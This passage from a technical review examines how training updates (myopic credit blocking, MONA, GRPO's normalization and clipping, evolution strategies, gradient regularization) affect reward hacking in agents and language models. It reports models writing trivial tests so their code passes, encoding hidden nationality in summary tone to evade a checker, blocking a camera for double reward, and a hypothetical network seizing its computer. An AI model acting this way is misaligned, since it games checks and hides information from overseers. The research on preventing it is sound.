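Wei Dai objected that a myopic network might still tamper with its evaluation. It could come to aim for a low number in the memory location that stores its current loss. This aim involves no later question, but a capable enough network might pursue it by taking over the computer. Demski agreed that myopia is therefore a weaker condition than fitting beliefs to the world. Another commenter doubted that training would produce such an aim, since the aim requires a detailed model of the computer.

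### Blocking credit between the words of a text

Researchers have applied literal stop-gradients to language models. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a fixed text, so its predictions cannot change what comes next. But its computations at one token can help it predict later tokens, because later positions can access them through attention. Ordinary training credits those computations for the later predictions.

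In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) blocked credit from later consequences while keeping the data and loss the same. They proved that, under strong assumptions including convexity, this training converges to weights that are best for the current prediction when earlier computations are treated as fixed.

The effect was large in an artificial task where some answers were a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs. A two-layer transformer does this best by computing each sine when its input arrives, before the sine is needed. When 30% of the answers required the sum, the normalized loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

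On real text, the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33. So most of the information that helped with later tokens was information the model would have computed for the current token anyway. When Wu and colleagues continued training existing models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training was wider for larger models.

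Even when credit from later consequences is blocked, a transformer can still learn to compute features at positions where they have no immediate use. It uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it is useful at one position can also appear at others. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured the effects of credit from later moves and credit through shared weights in a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Both helped the model represent squares that did not affect the next legal moves. They found no clear contribution to those representations from the next prediction itself.

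These experiments concern features rather than goals, but they suggest a weakness in myopic training of agents. If an action is rewarded immediately in some situations, shared weights could make the agent also take it in situations where it sets up a hack.

### MONA

The most direct test of whether blocking credit changes what an agent pursues comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

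$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

The policy-gradient version needs only a small change to ordinary training. The agent still completes whole episodes. The trainer then cuts each one into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if the reward does not already include it, and makes the usual update.

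In the two-step example, an overseer who sees no use in the setup might give it an approval of 0 and honest work an approval of 1, so honest work scores 2 and the setup scores 0. If the overseer recognized a legitimate investment that would bring a reward of 10 later, approval could make the agent choose it. The agent would then plan ahead only in ways that the overseer understands.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a causal diagram of this setup, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do.

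They tested the method in three environments. In the first two, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, with both the method and ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same reward at each step. Only ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first step credit for the second step's reward.

- In a programming task, the model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests. Each method had ten random seeds.
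- In a loan task, the model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the correct label, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The best possible average reward without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about that, and ordinary training scored higher, in five seeds each. Ordinary training had taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Changing the stated nationality sharply reduced that model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.
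- In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. MONA did the task as intended, while agents that optimized over more steps increasingly learned to block the camera.

MONA does more than steer exploration away from the hack. In the programming task, models trained by either method tried multi-step hacks. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and the policy unlearned the hack. MONA therefore changed the fixed point of training, which a rule must do to keep an agent away from a higher-reward hack it has already found.

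These results are good evidence about goals because the agents were competent and the step rewards in the language-model tasks were identical. However, those tasks had only two steps, and the experimenters designed them to make hacking likely. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

### When approval is weak or depends on outcomes

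An agent trained with MONA can account for long-term consequences only as far as its approval signal does. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, then added random noise. The noisier the approval, the more steps the agent needed to optimize over to do well. With no approval, it also needed to optimize over more steps to complete the task, although it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

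In theory, perfect approval leads to an optimal policy, and approval based on an expert's expected returns leads to a policy that performs at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained with MONA would probably miss a good strategy that no overseer could recognize in advance, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" in Go. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

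Using real outcomes to improve the approval can bring the hack back. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the score of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the two-step example, approval equal to the true later reward would give the setup 0 + 10 and honest work 1 + 1, the same credit as full-return training.

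In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried learned approval instead. He first checked the original result using the data Farquhar and colleagues had released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behavior in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. This confirms the published numbers but is not an independent rerun.

For the extension, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. His best agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his configurations used a single seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. His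 approval also relied on recognizing hacks in the training data, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognize.

Even with good approval, MONA does not rule out multi-step hacks. If the setup action earned an immediate reward of 2, myopic training could reinforce it for that reason, and the agent could then learn the exploit at the next step. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that hard-codes the answers its tests expect.

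### How an outer loop restores blocked credit

An agent's own updates can be myopic even when the training process as a whole is not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. The paper calls an incentive for this behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. A change to the learning algorithm can *reveal* a hidden incentive.

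In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. With $\gamma=0$, the agent should still defect, because cooperating raises only later reward. Agents trained with the REINFORCE policy gradient almost always defected.

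Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The individual updates still used $\gamma=0$, but the agents now often learned to cooperate, especially with large populations and short intervals. Agents that had cooperated earlier in an interval had higher rewards at its end, so their weights were more likely to survive. Selection therefore credited cooperation for its later rewards, which the individual updates ignored.

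Cooperation also spread when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward includes the benefit. The same correlation can affect Q-learning without any outer loop. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action compares cooperating after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, with defecting after defection, which gives −½. In 10 of 30 runs with $\gamma=0$, the Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time, although this required a specially chosen start.

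A supervised learner gave similar results. It had to predict two random quantities with mean zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Plain SGD almost never learned to exploit this, while population-based training with large populations often did. A commenter on *Partial Agency* had argued in 2019 that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce non-myopic models, but later withdrew the argument. These experiments show that selection among learners can produce non-myopic behavior, at least in very small models.

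Krueger and colleagues could mostly hide the incentives again by *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. But the technique did not help in their simulated news recommender, where the articles shown to users changed both the users' interests and who kept using the service. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed the users more than plain training did at the same accuracy.

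The credit assignment rule therefore has to include every process that lets consequences affect which weights are kept, including population-based training, automated tuning and a developer's choice among finished models. Krueger and colleagues call performance metrics "incomplete specifications" because the learning algorithm also determines how a system improves its score. In the two-step example, suppose a developer trains 20 agents on immediate reward alone, and one happens to take the setup action. If the developer keeps the agent with the highest total reward, they will choose that one, which scores 10 while the others score 2, even though no update credited its first action for the exploit.

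## Normalization and clipping terms in language-model reinforcement learning

An update determines which consequences an action gets credit for, but it can also contain terms that are not part of the reward. GRPO, which is used to train language models, has several such terms, and they can favor behavior that the reward does not specify.

### From average reward to the GRPO objective

Suppose a model answers a question $q$ with a sequence of tokens $o$ and receives a reward $R(o)$, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training should raise the average reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so

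$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big].$$

Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves this average unchanged. Probabilities always sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla\sum_o\pi_\theta=0$. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, which gives the usual policy gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(o)-b)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

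GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to each question and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

- The group baseline, $\mathrm{mean}(R)$, plays the part of $b$ and reduces noise.
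- Division by $\mathrm{std}(R)$, the group's standard deviation, rescales all the advantages for a question.
- Division by $|o_i|$, the number of tokens, averages over an answer's tokens instead of adding them up.
- Clipping stops a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.
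- The penalty with weight $\beta$ grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

The baseline is the only one of these terms that leaves the direction of the average gradient unchanged. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the derivation that the objective should include neither the standard deviation nor the length.

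The reference penalty changes the objective explicitly. If the penalty is exact, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}$. When an honest solution and a hack earn the same reward, this policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the hack earns 0.1 more and $\beta$ is 0.001, its odds relative to the honest solution grow by a factor of $e^{100}$, so a small penalty gives almost no protection against a hack that earns a higher reward. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate as the model's answers change, whereas a learned reward model might not.

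### Extra credit for rare successes

If one answer out of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1. Subtracting the mean alone would give advantages of 0.94 and 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation raises the ratio between them from just under 2 to almost 4.

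This division also changes what training maximizes. In a very large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by this amount gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so without the other extra terms, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over questions. Suppose one setting of the weights solves one question 42% of the time and another question never, while a second setting solves each 20% of the time. The first setting has the higher average reward (0.21 against 0.20), but the second has the higher average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (0.93 against 0.71). The division can therefore move the fixed point when a model can't do well on every question at once.

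Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the extra credit for rare successes often goes to lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on 10% of its attempts at a four-option question and otherwise picks at random. Lucky guesses then make up 22.5% of its answers, more than twice the share of reasoned successes. Both kinds of correct answer get the same advantage, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

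Wang and colleagues also count 56% of the problems in MATH, a standard training set, as having answers from a limited set, such as whole numbers from −100 to 100. This figure makes guessing sound easier than it is, since their estimates for each type of answer imply that a random guess would be right on only about 1.5% of the problems overall.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage however many others are correct, and scales the advantages of wrong answers so that the total is zero. Liu and colleagues propose a simpler change, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and by length. The table shows the advantages of correct and wrong answers in a group of 16.

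| Correct answers | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | SignBalance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.87 / −0.26 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 1 / −0.07 |
| 8 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 / −3.87 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 1 / −15 |

Within each row, all three methods have the same balance between correct and wrong answers, and only the weight of the whole question differs. SignBalance is therefore no better than GRPO at distinguishing a guess from a reasoned answer to the same question. It gives less weight to questions the model rarely gets right, where guesses probably make up more of the successes, and much more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right.

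(Dr. GRPO doesn't weight questions equally either. *DisCO* (2025) points out that its weight is still proportional to $p(1-p)$ and calls this a bias. But the exact gradient of average reward has the same property, because a question that the model almost always or almost never solves has little probability left to shift.)

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH with each method. On four benchmarks with small sets of possible answers, SignBalance averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.5%. On four with open answers, they were about equal, at 30.1% and 30.0%. The guessing account predicts this pattern. However, Dr. GRPO averaged 38.6% on the first four benchmarks, so removing the standard deviation along with the length term made almost no difference there. Some tests are also small, and the gain on AMC, a set of competition problems, is four problems out of 83. We also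 can't tell from accuracy alone whether the GRPO model had learned to guess more often.

### Longer wrong answers

Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of −1. After division by length, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short answer and 0.001 for the long one. Training discourages the short answer more strongly, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the bias acts only on questions that the model sometimes solves.

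This affects how to interpret the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers lengthened as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, the GRPO model's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model had similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter.

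Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization. *RL in Name Only* (2025) gives some independent evidence of that effect. In its experiments, a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, as expected when the penalty for an incorrect answer is divided by its length.

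The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is small in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average while correct answers stayed at 212.

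The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, GRPO's predecessor, although PPO's published formula does not include it. Long and short wrong answers both earn zero reward, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have no reason to expect the model to favor either. Padding wrong answers is a habit, however, and these experiments give no evidence that the models pursued length as a goal.

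### Random rewards that raised test scores

Training with rewards that carry no information is a stronger test of what the other terms contribute. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using GRPO with no reference penalty. They changed the reward but kept the algorithm and settings the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

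| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---:|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained on the uninformative rewards.

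Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that could explain the difference. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. Forcing the untrained model to begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%. One of the OLMo models wrote code in 98% of its answers but was more accurate without it, so strengthening the same behavior would not have helped that model.

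### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

A random reward is independent of the answer, so its advantage averages zero whatever the model wrote. Without clipping, the average gradient is therefore zero as well. Clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's ratio $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, positive advantages no longer push it up, but negative ones still push it down. Below $1-\epsilon$ the reverse holds. If $\mu$ is the average positive part of the advantage, the average gradient is $\nabla\rho$ times

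$$\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if }\rho<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\epsilon\le\rho\le1+\epsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if }\rho>1+\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

Clipping pulls each token back towards its earlier probability, but it can only push likely tokens up. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.85 would be pushed up if it fell below 0.68, but it would have to exceed 1.02 to be pushed down, which is impossible. A token with probability 0.02 would be pushed up below 0.016 and down above 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping strengthens whatever the model already does often, which for this model included writing code.

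Clipping can have an effect only if the trainer makes several updates on the same batch of answers, because every ratio starts at 1. Shao and colleagues removed this effect in two ways, by switching clipping off in the software and by changing the batch sizes so that each batch supplied a single update. Random rewards did not reliably increase accuracy or the use of code in either case.

Both tests have weaknesses. Changing the batch size also cut the number of updates to an eighth. Switching clipping off made the runs erratic, and some still reached high accuracy. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

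Co-author Nathan Lambert warned, based on the result, that if a faulty checker gives rewards that carry little information, training may push the model towards whatever bias the implementation has, such as a length bias (Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*).

### Memorized test problems and a low starting score

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (July 2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization* that the gains came mainly from test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

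Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards improved performance steadily. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the target, while the random one was always 0 or 1. But Shao and colleagues report similar results. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards based on something other than the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

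The starting score of 49.4% is also misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official prompt template and 69.0% with no template. Random rewards raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%, so much of the gain may have come from overcoming a poorly suited prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt improved the score by 19.4% without training.

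Memorization can't explain why random updates would push the model in any particular direction, so contamination does not replace the clipping account. Wu and colleagues therefore use the clipping formula too, and propose that correct answers to memorized problems consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping strengthens. For the unfamiliar arithmetic problems, they take 0.5 as a typical token probability, which gives clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and no systematic upward push. They disagree with Shao and colleagues about which prior behavior clipping amplifies. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorization and locates it in particular layers, but it counts questions as leaked if they changed from wrong to right during training, which assumes part of the conclusion.

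### Gains without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues challenged the clipping account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards using Shao and colleagues' settings, with and without clipping. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards and so tends to cancel over time. A correction one-seventeenth as large, if it kept a consistent direction, would match the accumulated noise after about 290 (17²) updates. The correction's small size therefore does not rule out an effect, though nobody has shown that its direction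 is that consistent.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping consistently affects *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. When they trained a model on random rewards, entropy fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so the gains did not come from the model becoming more certain. When they trained the same model on harder competition problems with clipping, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little.

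They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded and its performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen-Math, but these results don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

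Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total credit those answers receive by $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ on average. For groups of 16, this loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. Correct rewards would have given the correct answers exactly $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ in credit, so under random rewards they receive zero on average, whether the model is strong or weak.

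The cause remains disputed. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in a revision published two months after this challenge. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. There is stronger evidence that much of the headline gain reflects familiar test problems and a badly chosen prompt than there is for any explanation of how random updates produced the gain.

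### What depends on the clipping account

If clipping did cause the increase in code, this would be an unusually clear case of the credit assignment rule shaping a language model's behavior. The reward contained no information about code or correct answers, yet a term meant to keep training stable would have made an existing habit nearly universal. Pretraining would still determine which habit was strengthened, which is why the same rule could help one model and harm another. The change would also be in how the model solves problems rather than in what it is trying to achieve, since it answers the same question with or without Python.

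A similar bias could matter more if the habit were a reward hack. When a checker can't distinguish an honest solution from a hack, both earn the same reward, and clipping could strengthen whichever the model already produced more often. The random-reward experiments did not test this.

If clipping does not explain the gains from random rewards, the argument about the normalization terms still holds, because it rests on arithmetic that applies whatever caused those gains. Dividing by the standard deviation would still change how much weight GRPO gives each question relative to the others, and dividing by length would still reduce the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. In that case, the unclipped runs would mainly show that noisy training can move a model far from where it started, with results that vary from run to run.

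## Changing the update to reduce reward hacking

Clipping and length normalization affect behavior unintentionally, but several research groups have deliberately changed the update to try to stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward, without fixing the reward itself. MONA does this by withholding credit for later rewards. The methods below keep that credit but change how it affects the weights. Such a change could make a model less likely to find a hack, or prevent training from converging on a hack the model has already found. Most of the experiments don't distinguish between these two effects.

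### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a model without backpropagation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. Each step makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of every copy, and scores the copies' answers. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,\qquad Z_n = \frac{R(\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon_n)-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

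where $\varepsilon_n$ holds one standard normal random number per weight, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A weight goes up if it tended to be higher in the copies that scored well. No error travels backwards through the network, and no token receives credit of its own. With only 30 copies per step, Qiu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best of their reinforcement learning baselines. The method can therefore train a model competently.

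Their evidence on reward hacking comes from one small experiment. They trained the same model to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the correct answer was a single digit, any single symbol earned full reward. The experiment had two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short nonsense when the penalty for diverging from the base model was absent or had a weight of 0.01. Larger penalties prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced nonsense, even without such a penalty.

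Nonsense and a correct answer of the same length earn the same reward here, so the result doesn't show that evolution strategies would avoid a hack that earns more reward than a correct answer. In the supervised task of Langlois and Everitt, exploiting the flaw did earn more reward, and evolution strategies learned a policy that would exploit it.

The evidence is thin even for ties. Qiu and colleagues found no hacks in eight runs of evolution strategies across two settings, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31% (at the 95% level). Hacks may also have been absent partly because evolution strategies had not optimized the reward hard enough to reach them. A reward of 1 means a perfect length and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters. Evolution strategies averaged 0.889 and 0.919, so their answers to the test prompts missed the ideal length by roughly 220 and 160 characters,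 whereas a nonsense symbol of the right length would have scored 1. The published averages leave out the hacked GRPO runs, so they don't show how far those runs had pushed the score.

### Does averaging over noisy copies rule out narrow exploits?

Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that evolution strategies in effect maximize the average reward of models with nearby weights, $\mathbb{E}[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]$, so they should select against a hack that works only at very precise weights.

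Averaging selects against narrow solutions, whether or not they are hacks, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose honest behavior forms a bell-shaped peak in the reward with height 1 and width 1, and a hack forms a separate peak with height 2 and width 0.1. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ lowers the honest peak to 0.89 and the hack's peak to 0.39, so the honest peak is now higher. If the hack's peak also has width 1, it drops only to 1.79 and is still higher than the honest peak.

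It is less clear whether real exploits are narrow enough. The noise in these experiments has a standard deviation of about 0.001 along any one direction in weight space. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that training on one task with GRPO moved a 4-billion-parameter model a distance of 1.00. If a hack lies at a similar distance, noise of 0.001 along the path to it would hardly blur anything. Averaging could still matter if the hack is sensitive to many directions at once, but nobody has measured whether real hacks are. A peak ten times as wide as the noise keeps 99.5% of its height if it is that narrow in one direction, but less than 1% if it is that narrow in 1,000.

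Evolution strategies may instead have avoided the hack because their exploration rarely produced it, an explanation Qiu and colleagues also mention. GRPO samples each token at random, so it will occasionally produce a nonsense symbol and reinforce it. The noisy copies in evolution strategies always output their most likely token, so an unlikely symbol appears only if the noise makes it the most likely.

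Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they lack direct evidence for their smoothing account. One test would be to add the same noise to a GRPO model that had already learned the hack and see whether its reward collapses. Another would be to continue training that model with evolution strategies. Farquhar and colleagues ran the second kind of test on MONA.

The latest version of the paper adds stronger baselines, mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of puzzle, but the evidence on reward hacking still comes only from the conciseness task. On a conference poster, Qiu and colleagues claim only "less tendency to reward hacking", which is about as much as the experiment supports.

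### How far evolution strategies move the weights

Qiu and colleagues also found that, for a similar reward, evolution strategies changed the model's answers less than GRPO did. They measured the change by KL divergence, the quantity in GRPO's reference penalty. The weight study by Hoy and colleagues gives reasons not to read this smaller change as a sign of safety.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in a row, using GRPO without a reference penalty. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Most of that movement was random drift. In directions that don't affect the reward, the scores $Z_n$ are unrelated to the noise, so each update is a small random step. After $T$ steps, a model with $d$ weights should have drifted a squared distance of

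$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3.

The drift is harmful. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On the first task alone, evolution strategies changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, in line with the earlier finding. But later training affected other tasks more. Training on mathematics with evolution strategies shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats (the unit of KL divergence here), compared with 0.01 for GRPO, although the spillover varied a lot between seeds.

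Hoy and colleagues also mixed the weights of the two final models in different proportions and found no drop in accuracy. So on these tasks, the two rules did not reach solutions separated by a region of lower accuracy. The study examined accuracy and forgetting, so the results might differ with a hackable reward.

Distance from the base model poorly predicts reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit the base model already produces, while a large change may lead to outputs on which the reward is still accurate.

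### Penalizing steep gradients

Gradient regularization pursues flatness directly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the squared length of the gradient, which is large where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the reward. Let the loss $\mathcal L$ be the negative of the average reward. Each step computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once a small distance $\varepsilon$ along it:

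$$g=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),\qquad g'=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\varepsilon g),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big(g+\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The difference between the gradients shows how the slope is changing, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the update avoids steeper regions. Both gradients use the same sampled answers, so the method adds little computation time. In one experiment, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

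Why should flat ground make a flawed reward more accurate? The argument of Ackermann and colleagues has three steps.

1. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward.
2. Changing the weights slightly changes the model's answers slightly. At a flat maximum, similar answers should therefore receive similar rewards.
3. If the *true* reward also gives similar answers similar scores, then a large gap in the flawed reward between two similar answers must be a mistake. Fewer such gaps mean fewer mistakes of this kind.

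They put a number on the last step. Suppose two sampled answers have probability $P$ of lying within a distance $\delta$ of each other while their rewards differ by more than $K$, and suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $K > L\delta$, the flawed reward's error in predicting preferences between answers exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

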